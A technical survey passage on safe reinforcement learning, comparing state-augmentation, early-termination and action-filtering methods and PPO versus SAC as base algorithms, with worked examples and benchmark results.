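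On a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30, PPO, TRPO and SAC with the wrapper all kept their test episodes within the budget, while their Lagrangian versions and CPO sometimes exceeded it. SAC with the wrapper did best overall. On a double pendulum with a budget of 40, the average return of TRPO with the wrapper rose from 75 with a penalty of n = 0 to 84 at n = 1,000, then fell to 76 at n = 100,000. The 95th percentile of cost was below 40 at every setting. Rewards on that task are positive, so an agent that exceeds the budget loses reward even when the penalty is zero.

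On the double pendulum, a policy trained without z in its observation had to be cautious in every episode, so it left much of the budget unused and earned a lower return. With z included, a policy trained on a budget of 60 also worked about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets.

The wrapper can also make a policy much more cautious than its budget requires. On a Safety Gym task with one fixed hazard near the goal and a budget of 20, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 19.2 and a return of 2.96, but a tenth of its episodes had a cost of 52 or more. TRPO with the wrapper had an average cost of 0.19 and a return of 2.77.

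### Simmer

Sauté RL does not address violations during training. Simmer tries to reduce them by starting with a small budget and raising it gradually. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) argues from experience that smaller budgets produce smaller bursts of cost early on. One version of Simmer uses a proportional-integral controller, which raises the budget when measured cost is below a reference schedule and lowers it when cost is above. Another trains a small Q-learning agent to raise, keep or lower the budget.

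On the pendulum, both versions reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit, although an initial burst of violations remained. The developers consider this burst unavoidable without further assumptions, because the agent has to encounter the danger to learn about it.

The Safety Gym tests used a simple schedule of budgets (10, 15, 20 and 25), and they trained PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier rather than unmodified PPO. Across six tasks, the schedule cut the cost rate by 22 to 30 per cent. On the easier Point goal task, the cost rate fell from 0.0251 to 0.0177 and the return fell from 26.2 to 25.2. On the Car goal task, the return fell further, from 27.5 to 24.0.

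Most of this gain probably comes from the schedule's lower average limit. If the four stages were equally long, the limit would average 17.5, which is a cost rate of 0.0175. Five of the six measured rates were close to that, between 0.0177 and 0.0183. A constant limit of 17.5 might have prevented as much harm. The schedule lets the final policy use the full limit of 25, but the agent needs more experience because it learns a series of policies.

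Changing the budget affects PPO only briefly, because PPO discards each batch after using it, though its critic has to adjust. In SAC, the change can make the replay buffer inconsistent. If z is the fraction of the budget remaining, one unsafe step lowers z by 0.1 when the budget is 10 but by 0.04 when it is 25, so transitions stored under the old budget record the wrong change in z. Storing the remaining budget in units of cost avoids this, because a new budget then changes only the starting value.

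### Ending the episode at a violation

An agent learns little from steps taken after its budget has run out, so the environment could end the episode there. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) does this when the total cost exceeds the limit, and adds a termination reward. The paper proves that, in deterministic environments, the optimal policy matches that of the constrained problem if this reward is low enough.

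In PPO, the advantage sum stops at the violation and omits the critic's prediction for the next state. If the critic predicted 10 for the current state and the last reward was 1, the one-step error is 1 − 10 = −9, plus the termination reward. In SAC, the buffer marks the transition as final, and the critic's target is the reward alone. The pseudocode in Sun and colleagues' paper still adds the predicted value of the next state to the target. The episode stops there, so no stored transition starts from that state, and nothing corrects a wrong prediction of its value.

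Termination keeps the agent from using up experience in forbidden states. In one special case, where half the states are forbidden and inescapable, it roughly halves the worst-case reward lost during learning, in theory. But it may also keep the agent from ever seeing safe states that lie beyond a danger. Sun and colleagues call this limited state visitation and treat it as the main obstacle. They addressed it by adding to TD3 a recurrent network that summarises recent steps, so they did change the algorithm.

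In a maze with lava, the method succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on an easy layout and 8 of 10 on a hard one. PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in 3 runs on the easy layout and 1 on the hard one, and CPO in 4 and 0. A separate test suggests that some of the gain came from the recurrent network, which clearly beat plain TD3 when every episode started from the same place but helped less when starts were random.

For tasks with a budget, they found that ending the episode at the first unsafe step worked better in practice. On a Car navigation task, this gave a lower cost and a higher reward than adding the remaining budget and time to the observation. They acknowledge that ending the episode early can fail when the task is impossible without some cost.

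### Ending it with a probability

Constraints as Terminations, the method in *CaT*, replaces the abrupt ending with a probability that grows with the violation. For each constraint, the probability is

p = p_max × min(1, violation / largest recent violation),

and the method uses the highest p among all constraints. The largest recent violation is a moving average over batches. Suppose a joint exceeds its torque limit of 3 newton-metres by 0.5, and p_max is 0.25. If the largest recent violation is 2, p is about 0.06. If training has reduced the largest violation to 0.5, the same excess gives p = 0.25, so the constraint tightens as the robot improves.

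The simulation does not actually stop. PPO multiplies the reward by 1 − p and uses p as a fractional end-of-episode flag, which makes the critic's one-step error

(1 − p)(r + γV(s′)) − V(s).

In the earlier example with a reward of 1 and predicted values of 10 and 12, the error is 2.88 without a violation, −0.34 at p = 0.25 and −10 at p = 1. The violation removes a fraction p of all the reward the agent could still collect. This reduction scales with the rewards, so it needs no separate weight, but it is small wherever little reward remains.

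For SAC, the corresponding target would be

y = (1 − p)(r + γ[min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂) − α log π(a′|s′)]).

The buffer would have to hold a fraction instead of a yes-or-no flag. It should also store the raw violations, because a stored p would go out of date as p_max and the largest recent violation change during training. The *CaT* experiments used only PPO.

"Constraints as Terminations" trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints. The maximum termination probability, p_max, was 1 for collisions and excessive foot forces, and rose from 0.05 to 0.25 for the other constraints. On flat ground in simulation, the robot earned a reward of 683 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. The paper's own implementation of normalised P3O earned 593 and exceeded a limit 8 per cent of the time. On a real obstacle course, the robot succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts and again exceeded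 a torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time.

### When termination teaches inaction

With p_max = 1 for every constraint, the simulated robot earned no reward, just as it had when every violation ended the episode. *CaT* concludes that such strict enforcement hinders exploration.

A robot can also learn that doing nothing is best. On the real course, the robot often stood still instead of climbing stairs sideways, and succeeded in only 42.5 per cent of attempts. *CaT* reports another version trained with a constraint on following the commanded speed, so that standing still also counted as a violation. Success on those stairs rose to 85 per cent, but torque violations across the course rose to 1.7 per cent.

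Negative rewards create the opposite problem. If a robot receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal 50 steps away, reaching the goal gives a discounted return of about −39, while breaking the constraint on the first step ends the episode with a return of −1. Unless the termination reward is sufficiently negative, the robot learns to break the constraint. *CaT* therefore assumes positive rewards, and *SoloParkour* (2024), which applies the same method to a robot with a camera, adds 0.5 to the reward at every step and raises any negative total to zero.

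That bonus makes caution more attractive. At γ = 0.99, standing still safely forever is worth 50. Suppose moving would earn another 20 in total but carries a 30 per cent risk of immediate termination. Moving is then worth 0.7 × 70 = 49, so the robot stays still. Without the bonus, it would move, for an expected return of 14.

SAC needs a larger margin because the value of surviving also includes the entropy term. With two motors and the usual entropy target of −2, this term averages −0.4 per step at α = 0.2. A reward of 0.3 per step would then give a net value of −0.1, so the agent would still gain by ending the episode.

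### Safety terminations and time limits

Most simulated episodes also end at a fixed time limit that is unrelated to the agent's behaviour. Suppose the critic predicts 50 for each of the last two states of a safe episode and the final reward is zero. If the time limit exists only for convenience in training, PPO should include the critic's prediction for the final state, which gives an error of 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5. Code that treats the time limit as a termination gives an error of −50 instead and discourages good actions. Code that treats a violation as a time limit gives an error of −0.5 when it should be −50, so the agent is barely penalised for breaking the constraint.

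PPO discards a wrong flag along with the batch that contains it, while SAC can replay it for as long as the transition stays in the buffer. In SAC, the error also spreads to earlier states through the critic's targets.

When the cost limit covers a fixed period, the time left matters too. A robot that is allowed five more unsafe steps should behave differently with 10 steps to go than with 900. Sun and colleagues therefore include both the remaining budget and the remaining time in the state for such tasks. Sauté RL adds only the budget, and if the critic's estimates include returns beyond the time limit, the policy is trained to make that budget last longer than necessary.

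### Comparisons with PPO-Lagrangian

The OmniSafe benchmark also covers these wrappers, with the same cost limit of 25. The last two columns are averages over the navigation tasks.

| Method | Speed limits met (of 6) | Navigation limits met (of 8) | Navigation cost | Navigation return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 3 | 32.6 | 4.6 |
| Sauté PPO | 6 | 6 | 26.2 | 1.2 |
| PPO with Simmer | 6 | 4 | 25.8 | 1.6 |
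| PPO with early termination | 6 | 8 | 23.8 | 8.8 |

Sauté PPO met more cost limits than PPO-Lagrangian, but its return was much lower on navigation tasks. Its return was negative on all four button tasks, so the robot was making no useful progress, and its cost was still around 50 on the two Car button tasks.

Early termination looks best on both measures, but its cost was exactly 25.00, with no variation, on five of the eight navigation tasks, evidently because the environment was stopping episodes at the limit. Without that stop, those policies would go on to exceed the limit, so the result is useful only where a deployed robot can also halt safely.

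A more recent comparison favours Sauté PPO, though it provides little evidence about safety. In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to shift electricity demand on a small distribution network, with a cost for voltages outside a safe band. They ran each method with five seeds and three million steps.

| Method | Energy lost (MWh) | Voltage violations per step |
|---|---|---|
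| PPO | 1.936 | 0.0003 |
| Sauté PPO | 1.937 | 0.0029 |
| SAC | 2.318 | 0.0548 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.411 | 0.0173 |
| No control | 2.891 | 0.2067 |

Unconstrained PPO was the safest, because reducing losses also kept voltages in range. Sauté PPO had a budget of 192 violations per episode, but only about 10 occurred even with no control, so the penalty probably never applied and the method was close to plain PPO. PPO-Lagrangian had a limit of zero, so its multiplier λ could never fall.

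### How far "any algorithm" holds

Sootla and colleagues describe Sauté RL as "plug-n-play", which is fair in that the wrapper runs with any base algorithm, but it can suit some much better than others. They applied it to two model-based methods without significant trouble, but tested it with SAC only on the pendulum. They used TRPO for the harder tasks, partly because it lost the least performance relative to its Lagrangian version. In OmniSafe's results, Sauté TRPO had an average navigation return of 3.2, against 1.2 for Sauté PPO.

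Changing the environment also moves the tuning from the algorithm to the environment. Sauté RL needs a penalty n, Simmer needs a schedule, early termination needs a termination reward, and *CaT* needs a p_max for each constraint and rewards that stay positive. PPO-Lagrangian raises its penalty if the measured cost stays too high, but if the penalty in Sauté RL is too small, the designer has to notice, increase it and train again.

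## The case for correcting actions before they are executed

Penalties, constrained updates and altered rewards work through learning, so they prevent a harmful action only once the agent has learned to avoid it. An action filter instead checks each proposed action and changes it if it is unsafe. The filter can prevent harm from the first step of training, but the designer has to know enough about the system to tell which actions are safe.

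Checking an action only one step ahead may not be enough to prevent a collision. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall, covers 2 metres per step and needs 15 metres to stop. No action will cause a collision in the next step, but a crash is already unavoidable. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an action as provably safe only if every state it could lead to is safe and offers another provably safe action. A robot that starts in a state with such an action can stay safe for the whole episode.

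### Masking, replacement and projection

Filters differ in how they handle unsafe actions. Masking prevents the policy from choosing them. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe, masking removes it and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Replacement substitutes a safe action, which may come from a fallback controller or a random draw. Projection picks the safe action nearest to the one the policy proposed.

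Masking is harder with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole action range to fit inside the safe range, which also changes proposed actions that were already safe. In the table, a motor command can be anything from −1 to 1 but is safe only between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Filter | Result for a proposal of 0.4 | Result for a proposal of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback that stops the motor | 0.4 | 0 |
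| Random safe replacement | 0.4 | anything from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Projection | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Masking by rescaling | 0.2 | 0.45 |

A fallback is the simplest option because the designer needs only one safe action for each state. Projection stays closest to the policy's choice, but it requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, and Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave that problem without a solution. Projection also puts the action on the edge of the safe set, so very few safe actions may remain after several corrections in a row.

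### The safety layer

For some constraints, projection takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, train a network to predict how a measured quantity, such as a temperature, responds to the next action. Their model is

next cost ≈ b + g·a,

where b is the current value and the vector g, which the network computes from the state, gives the effect of each part of the action. The safety layer looks for the action a′ closest to the proposal a that keeps the predicted cost within the limit d:

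minimise ½‖a′ − a‖² subject to b + g·a′ ≤ d.

The Lagrangian is ½‖a′ − a‖² + ν(b + g·a′ − d), where ν is a multiplier that the layer computes afresh for each action. Setting its slope in a′ to zero gives a′ = a − νg. If the proposal breaks the limit, the corrected action should meet it exactly, so b + g·a − ν(g·g) = d. Therefore

ν = max(0, (b + g·a − d) / (g·g)).

Suppose a = (1, 0), g = (2, 1), b = 0.5 and d = 1. The proposal has a predicted cost of 2.5, which is 1.5 over the limit. Since g·g = 5, ν is 0.3, and the corrected action is

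(1, 0) − 0.3 × (2, 1) = (0.4, −0.3).

Its predicted cost is 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1, exactly the limit.

With several constraints, the layer computes ν for each and corrects only for the one with the largest ν. This correction is right if at most one constraint is active at a time. Suppose the second motor in the example can't go below −0.2. Clipping the corrected action to (0.4, −0.2) raises the predicted cost to 1.1, whereas the nearest action that satisfies both constraints is (0.35, −0.2). Dalal and colleagues argue that one active constraint is a reasonable assumption in navigation, where usually only one obstacle is closest.

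In "Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces", Dalal et al. trained a cost model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, then used it in a safety layer that corrects the actions chosen by DDPG, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy. In simulated tasks that required an object to stay inside a bounded region, they report no violations during reinforcement learning, and faster learning than without the layer. But the random episodes ended whenever they broke a constraint, so collecting the initial data could itself be unsafe. On a real machine, the data would have to come from existing logs or from operation under a backup controller.

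The layer's corrections are also only as accurate as its model. If the true g in the example were (2.5, 1), the corrected action would have a cost of 1.2. Dalal and colleagues set the limits slightly inside the true boundaries, mainly to leave room for inertia, but such a margin also helps keep small model errors from causing violations.

### What a guarantee requires

A control barrier function is a function h of the state that is zero or more wherever the system is safe. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

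dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive constant, so the system must approach danger more slowly the closer it gets. Suppose a robot sets its speed v towards a wall at distance x. With h = x and κ = 1 per second, the condition is v ≤ x. The robot may approach at 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.5 from half a metre. If wind could add up to 0.2 metres per second, the filter has to lower each of these speeds by 0.2.

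If the robot controls its acceleration instead, distance alone is not a valid barrier function, because the robot may be moving too fast to stop. With maximum braking of 1 metre per second squared, h = x − v²/2 also accounts for the stopping distance. At 4 metres from the wall and 3 metres per second, h is −0.5, so the robot can no longer avoid a collision.

Logical shields enforce rules about sequences of events, such as "do not enter the crossing until the light is green". In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues introduced a shield that converts such rules into a finite state machine to track which events have happened. The learner submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

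| Filter | Model it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Dynamics that depend linearly on the action, and a bound on disturbances | Finding a valid h, especially with moving obstacles |
| Predictive control, which plans a route back to a safe region | Dynamics over several steps, and a region the system can stay in safely | Solving the plan fast enough |
| Reachability analysis, which calculates every state the system could enter | Dynamics, and a bound on disturbances | Computation, since one standard version is infeasible beyond about four state dimensions |
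| Logical shield | A finite set of states and all possible transitions between them | The work of building the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states |

The model can be much simpler than the real system, as long as it covers everything the system could do that matters for safety. The guarantee fails if a disturbance exceeds its assumed bound or if the sensors are less accurate than assumed. Cautious bounds make this less likely but also block more safe actions, and a very cautious filter might keep the robot standing still.

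### Learned filters

If no such model is available, a critic can take its place. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan et al., 2020) combines SAC with a safety critic, which predicts the discounted probability of a future failure. This critic learns from stored transitions, much like the cost critics used in penalties, but a high prediction blocks the action before it is executed. The agent can then sample another action from the policy or take a null action, such as not moving.

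Recovery RL (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2021) uses a separate recovery policy as the fallback. The task policy learns only to maximise reward, and the recovery policy learns only to reduce the risk of failure. When the safety critic rates the task policy's proposed action as too risky, the agent executes the recovery policy's action instead. Using two policies avoids the conflict between reward and safety that arises when one actor is trained on both, as in SAC-Lagrangian.

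The critic's discount factor determines how early the filter reacts. Suppose the filter blocks any action with a predicted value above 0.1. If failure is certain 21 steps later, the correct prediction at a discount factor of 0.9 is about 0.11, so the filter intervenes. At a discount factor of 0.5, the filter intervenes only once failure is three steps away.

A learned filter offers no hard guarantee, and Krasowski and colleagues class Recovery RL as a probabilistic method. The filter lets a dangerous action through if the critic underestimates its risk. It also blocks safe actions whose risk the critic overestimates, so the agent never collects the experience that would correct the mistake.

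### Which action to store

After a correction there are two actions, the one the policy proposed and the one the robot executed. Which one is stored affects PPO and SAC differently.

Suppose commands above 0.5 are unsafe, and the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.2. About 98 per cent of proposals are unsafe, and projection changes each of these to 0.5 before the robot executes it. If PPO stores 0.5 as the action, it computes its probability ratio from a distribution that did not produce the data. Lowering the policy's mean from 0.9 to 0.86 raises the ratio for 0.5 to 1.46, far beyond the usual clipping range, although the robot would still execute 0.5 about 96 per cent of the time.

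Critic errors also stop cancelling out when nearly every stored action is 0.5. An advantage estimate that is too high for every action then almost always pushes the mean down, whereas with actions sampled from the policy it would push the mean up about as often as down.

SAC is off-policy, so it can learn from executed actions. But its actor samples new actions from the unfiltered policy and follows the critic's gradient at those actions. In the example, most of them would be commands near 0.9, which the robot has never executed, so no data would correct the critic there. The critic's target has the same problem if it uses an unfiltered action in the next state.

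Storing the proposed action makes the filter part of the environment, like a reward or observation wrapper. PPO's probability ratios are then correct, and SAC's critic learns from the kind of actions its actor proposes. However, if the filter caps actions at 0.5, proposals of 0.6 and 0.9 have identical outcomes. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. An accurate critic assigns the same value to every proposal above 0.5, so SAC's actor gets no gradient back towards the safe range.

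Aliasing can also undermine SAC's exploration. Proposals spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 have an entropy of −0.69, above the usual target of −1 for one motor. The policy would be random enough to meet SAC's target even though the robot always executed 0.5.

Resampling, which draws from the policy until it finds a safe action, causes a different mismatch for PPO. If only 20 per cent of the policy's probability lies on safe actions, the robot executes each safe action five times as often as it would without resampling. Suppose an update doubles the probability of every safe action, raising their total to 40 per cent. PPO calculates a ratio of 2 for each, but the distribution of executed actions has not changed.

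### Results for PPO and SAC

Krasowski and colleagues compared these choices on a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with ten seeds per setting. They tested SAC, TD3, the value-based algorithm DQN, and two versions of PPO, one with continuous and one with discrete actions. The table shows the average reward on the quadrotor after training, where closer to zero is better, and the percentage of steps in which the filter changed the action. The PPO results in the table are for continuous actions.

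| Learner and filter | Proposed action stored | Proposed action stored, with a penalty for interventions | Executed action stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, random replacement | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) |
| PPO, projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) | −0.44 (68%) |
| SAC, random replacement | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| SAC, projection | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.19 (49%) |
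| TD3, random replacement | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) |
| TD3, projection | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.21 (28%) |

PPO did worst with both filters when it stored executed actions, which matches the theory. SAC performed almost the same either way, so the actor's queries at untested actions did little harm on this task. Krasowski and colleagues recommend storing the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and storing the executed action only with off-policy learners.

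No filtered run broke a constraint. Without a filter, the same three learners had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent on the quadrotor even after training, and much lower rewards. However, unfiltered PPO with discrete actions also had no violations in the final tests, and its reward of −0.11 equalled the best filtered result.

Replacement performed best on average across the five learners, ahead of projection and masking. This ranking may not hold on other tasks, because both tasks here reward staying near a balanced position in the middle of the safe region, where a random safe action reduces reward only slightly. In a task where the best route runs close to an obstacle, projection might lose less reward than replacement.

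### Policies that depend on the filter

The policies committed no violations, but they differed greatly in what they had learned. SAC with projection had a fairly good reward, but the filter was still correcting about half its actions after training, so without the filter it would often take unsafe actions. Even at a 5 per cent intervention rate, the filter has to stay in place after training unless the designer can show that the policy is safe without it.

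Adding a filter only after training creates a mismatch between training and deployment, because the policy has never experienced the corrections. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for including safeguards in training to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. It adapts differentiable safeguards to algorithms that, unlike PPO and SAC, take gradients through the simulator, and tests them on three control tasks.

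A penalty for interventions can reduce the learner's dependence on them by giving different unsafe proposals different values. In the safety-layer example, (1, 0) and (3, 1) both become (0.4, −0.3). If the penalty is the squared distance between proposal and correction, it is 0.45 for the first and 8.45 for the second. The penalty therefore favours proposals closer to the safe set.

The penalty also changes the task, so its weight matters. Markgraf and colleagues tested this with A2C, which is on-policy like PPO but lacks its clipped objective. On a pendulum task, a weight of 0.5 raised the average return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 raised it only to −156. On a navigation task where an obstacle always lay between the start and the goal, a weight of 1 lowered the return from −19 to −50 and raised the average number of interventions from 57 to 100.

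### Putting the filter inside the policy

A designer can also treat projection as the last layer of the policy network and pass gradients through it. The critic needs to evaluate only safe actions, which avoids a flat critic, but the projection removes part of the gradient. In the safety-layer example, any change along g = (2, 1) leaves the executed action the same as long as the proposal remains unsafe. A critic gradient of (1, 0) therefore reaches the policy as (0.2, −0.4), and the projection completely removes a gradient of (−2, −1), which would move the proposal straight back towards the safe set.

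Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. For A2C with generalised advantage estimates, the training updates are also identical, because the critic takes only the state as input. PPO's critic does too, but the proof does not cover PPO's clipped objective. SAC's actor, like TD3's, is trained using the critic's gradient with respect to the action, so TD3 is a closer guide to SAC's behaviour than A2C is.

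One study tested TD3 on four tasks, with seven training runs per setting. One remedy for the lost gradient adds the distance between the proposed and safe actions to the actor's loss. Another, proposed in the study, trains a second critic to predict future intervention penalties. The table shows average returns with the best of four weights for each remedy.

| Task | Filter in the environment | The same with a penalty | Filter in the policy | The same with the better remedy |
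|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy did clearly worse on three of the four tasks. Markgraf and colleagues explain that projection always removes part of the gradient, whereas the critic is flat only if it is perfectly accurate. An imperfect critic may still give the actor a useful gradient.

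With a remedy, the filter in the policy had the highest return on three tasks. Part of this advantage may come from selection, since the last column shows the best of eight settings and the penalty column shows the best of four. Training also took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long as with the filter in the environment, mainly because the algorithm had to differentiate through the optimisation problem.

### Learning to generate only feasible actions

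*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) avoids most corrections by training two policies in turn. The first learns to map any input z to a feasible action for the current state, and to cover all feasible actions evenly. It learns by querying a feasibility model, without acting in the environment. PPO or SAC then trains the second policy to choose z.

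Suppose a vehicle has to steer around an obstacle, so its steering command must be below −0.4 or above 0.4. Projection moves a proposed command of 0.1 to 0.4, but a policy that has converged on the right-hand route has to cross the unsafe commands between −0.4 and 0.4 to explore the left. Action mapping can assign negative values of z to the left-hand route and positive values to the right, so a small change in z switches between them.

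The algorithm stores z instead of the action, so PPO can compute its ratio from the distribution that produced the data, and SAC's critic trains on the same kind of output that its actor produces. Theile and colleagues also tried training SAC on the final actions and found no advantage over ordinary SAC.

They tested the PPO version on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to reach a target pose among up to 20 obstacles. The feasibility model was exact, and stopping was always safe. With three runs per method:

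- Replacing unsafe actions with no movement prevented all violations, but the agent hardly learned at first, presumably because the filter replaced most of its actions.
- Resampling learned faster than plain PPO at first and then became unstable, which Theile and colleagues attribute to the incorrect probability ratio.
- Projection and action mapping both learned faster than PPO-Lagrangian and reached higher returns, with action mapping slightly ahead and causing fewer violations.
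- Action mapping with no movement as a fallback had the highest return and no violations.

The SAC version had to plan paths for a vehicle that, like a fixed-wing aircraft, could neither stop nor turn sharply. The feasibility model was only approximate, and there was no simple fallback. Plain SAC and SAC with resampling always ended their episodes by breaking a constraint. SAC-Lagrangian had slightly fewer violations but did not learn the task. Projection did much better, and action mapping did best.

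Action mapping was also cheaper than projection, even including the time needed to train the first policy.

| Method | Training time for the arm, with PPO | Training time for path planning, with SAC | Time per decision on a graphics processor (arm / path planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 11.6 hours | 13.0 hours | 0.9 / 1.3 ms |
| Projection | 23.5 hours | 22.0 hours | 7.2 / 10.9 ms |
| Action mapping | 16.8 hours | 16.3 hours | 1.5 / 2.3 ms |

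Theile and colleagues do not claim guaranteed safety, because the first policy still generates some infeasible actions. The method also needs a reasonably accurate feasibility model. In the path-planning task, the model checked points along each proposed path. With only four points, action mapping did little better than plain SAC. Performance improved with more points, up to about 32.

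## Whether PPO or SAC is the better base

Researchers who prefer PPO argue that fresh data from the current policy gives an unbiased estimate of its cost, so the penalty settles at the right level and the finished policy stays near its limit. Those who prefer SAC reply that PPO needs far more experience, and so causes more unsafe events, before it learns anything useful. Both claims can be true, since the first is about the finished policy's cost and the second is about unsafe events during training.

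Suppose PPO trains for ten million steps at exactly the usual cost limit, 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, while SAC trains for one million steps at double that rate and finishes over the limit. PPO has the safer final policy, but its training contained 250,000 unsafe steps and SAC's only 50,000. Comparing only cost rates would favour PPO and miss this difference in total harm. But if a designer has to train SAC ten times on the real machine to find settings that work, those runs together contain 500,000 unsafe steps, twice as many as in the PPO run.

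### Comparisons with equal budgets

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi et al., 2025) trained a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up from random poses. The task had no reward, only constraints, such as reaching the target pose at the last step and not falling over. Each constraint had its own multiplier, so the algorithm learned the weights that a designer normally tunes by hand. The study compared PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and a version of SAC whose critic predicts 32 points on the distribution of returns instead of only the average. Training lasted a million iterations on one simulated robot, and the learning curves are averages over five seeds.

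PPO-Lagrangian failed to learn the task. SAC-Lagrangian eventually performed about as well as the version with the distributional critic, but learned more slowly. A pendulum test suggests why PPO struggled. When the angle constraint applied only at the last step, PPO-Lagrangian failed again and both versions of SAC succeeded. With an untrained critic and PPO's common settings (γ = 0.99 and g = 0.95), a signal at the end of an episode reaches an action 50 steps earlier at only 5 per cent of its strength. SAC can replay the final transition many times and pass its value back through the critic's targets.

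This is strong evidence for SAC on tasks with late, sparse constraints and little data. It is weaker evidence about ordinary constrained tasks, because the tasks here have no reward to trade off against cost. The paper also lists hyperparameters only for the distributional version of SAC, so poor settings may have contributed to PPO's failure.

The driving experiments by Li and colleagues did include a reward, and they trained PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier for as many steps as SAC-Lagrangian. The table shows how many of the 2,000 test episodes per scenario ended in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of it.

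| Scenario | PPO with PID | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 430 | 196 |
| Intersection | 214 | 53 |
| T-junction | 289 | 81 |

PPO also had two to three times as many unsafe events as SAC during training, so SAC was better on both final safety and total harm. But each figure comes from a single training run, and neither method came close to meeting the limit. Each unsafe event had a cost of 10 and the limit was 0.01, which allows one event per 1,000 episodes. The experiment therefore measured how quickly each algorithm learned to drive, and provides little evidence of how accurately either can hold a limit.

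On the same paper's navigation tasks, with ten seeds and a limit of 10, whether on-policy or off-policy methods did better depended on the measure. The on-policy methods, including PPO with Simmer, kept to the limit but earned much lower returns than the off-policy ones.

### What a short budget measures

Even without constraints, a fixed training budget can produce a large gap between PPO and SAC. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) trained both for four million steps to control a two-armed space robot. Over five seeds, SAC succeeded in 78.6 per cent of attempts and PPO in 7.4 per cent. SAC first reached 80 per cent after a median of 1.6 million steps. PPO had not reached 80 per cent when training stopped, so the paper rightly treats the time it would need as unknown.

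Adding a constraint makes short training runs a bigger problem for PPO, because the multiplier also needs time to grow. With batches of 20,000 steps, PPO-Lagrangian updates its multiplier λ only 50 times in a million steps. At SafePO's learning rate of 0.035 with Adam, λ can rise to about 1.75 in that time. If the task needs a multiplier of 5, PPO will finish over the limit even if its cost measurements are accurate. The same settings would allow 25,000 updates over 500 million steps, the length of the *CRAX* runs.

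A very long equal budget favours PPO, because SAC's sample efficiency stops mattering once both algorithms have had enough data. Giving PPO ten times as many steps as SAC is reasonable for comparing final policies when simulation takes little compute. That comparison cannot show which algorithm causes less harm while learning unless it also counts the unsafe events in PPO's extra steps.

### Final cost on other benchmarks

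*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested constrained algorithms on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power generators and managing inventories. The table covers eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. A method is Pareto-efficient if no other method has both a higher reward and a lower violation.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Tasks where Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|
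| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 7 |
| CPO | 4 | 1 |
| P3O | 3 | 2 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2 | 4 |
| SAC with PID | 1 | 3 |

TRPO-Lagrangian's results support the case for fresh data, but they are not evidence for PPO itself, and PPO-Lagrangian was not tested. P3O, which uses PPO's clipped loss, met the limit on only one more task than SAC-Lagrangian and was Pareto-efficient on fewer. Using fresh data also did not make training costs a reliable guide to later behaviour. Costs in evaluation differed greatly from those at the end of training on two tasks for SAC-Lagrangian and on four for P3O.

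SAC can also meet limits consistently with a suitable multiplier and critics. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) tested algorithms on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on six tasks, SAC with PID control on seven, and their variant on all ten. Like the method of Hogewind and colleagues, their variant sets the multiplier λ from the measured costs of recent episodes.

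These figures are not directly comparable with PPO results from other papers. On the half-cheetah speed task, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 7.2 here but 195.3 in the SGPC experiments, under the same nominal limit. A difference that large between two versions of one algorithm could easily hide any difference between PPO and SAC. The testing method also matters, because Keswani and colleagues used deterministic test runs, which leave out any extra cost from the randomness SAC uses in training.

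### Entropy when few actions are safe

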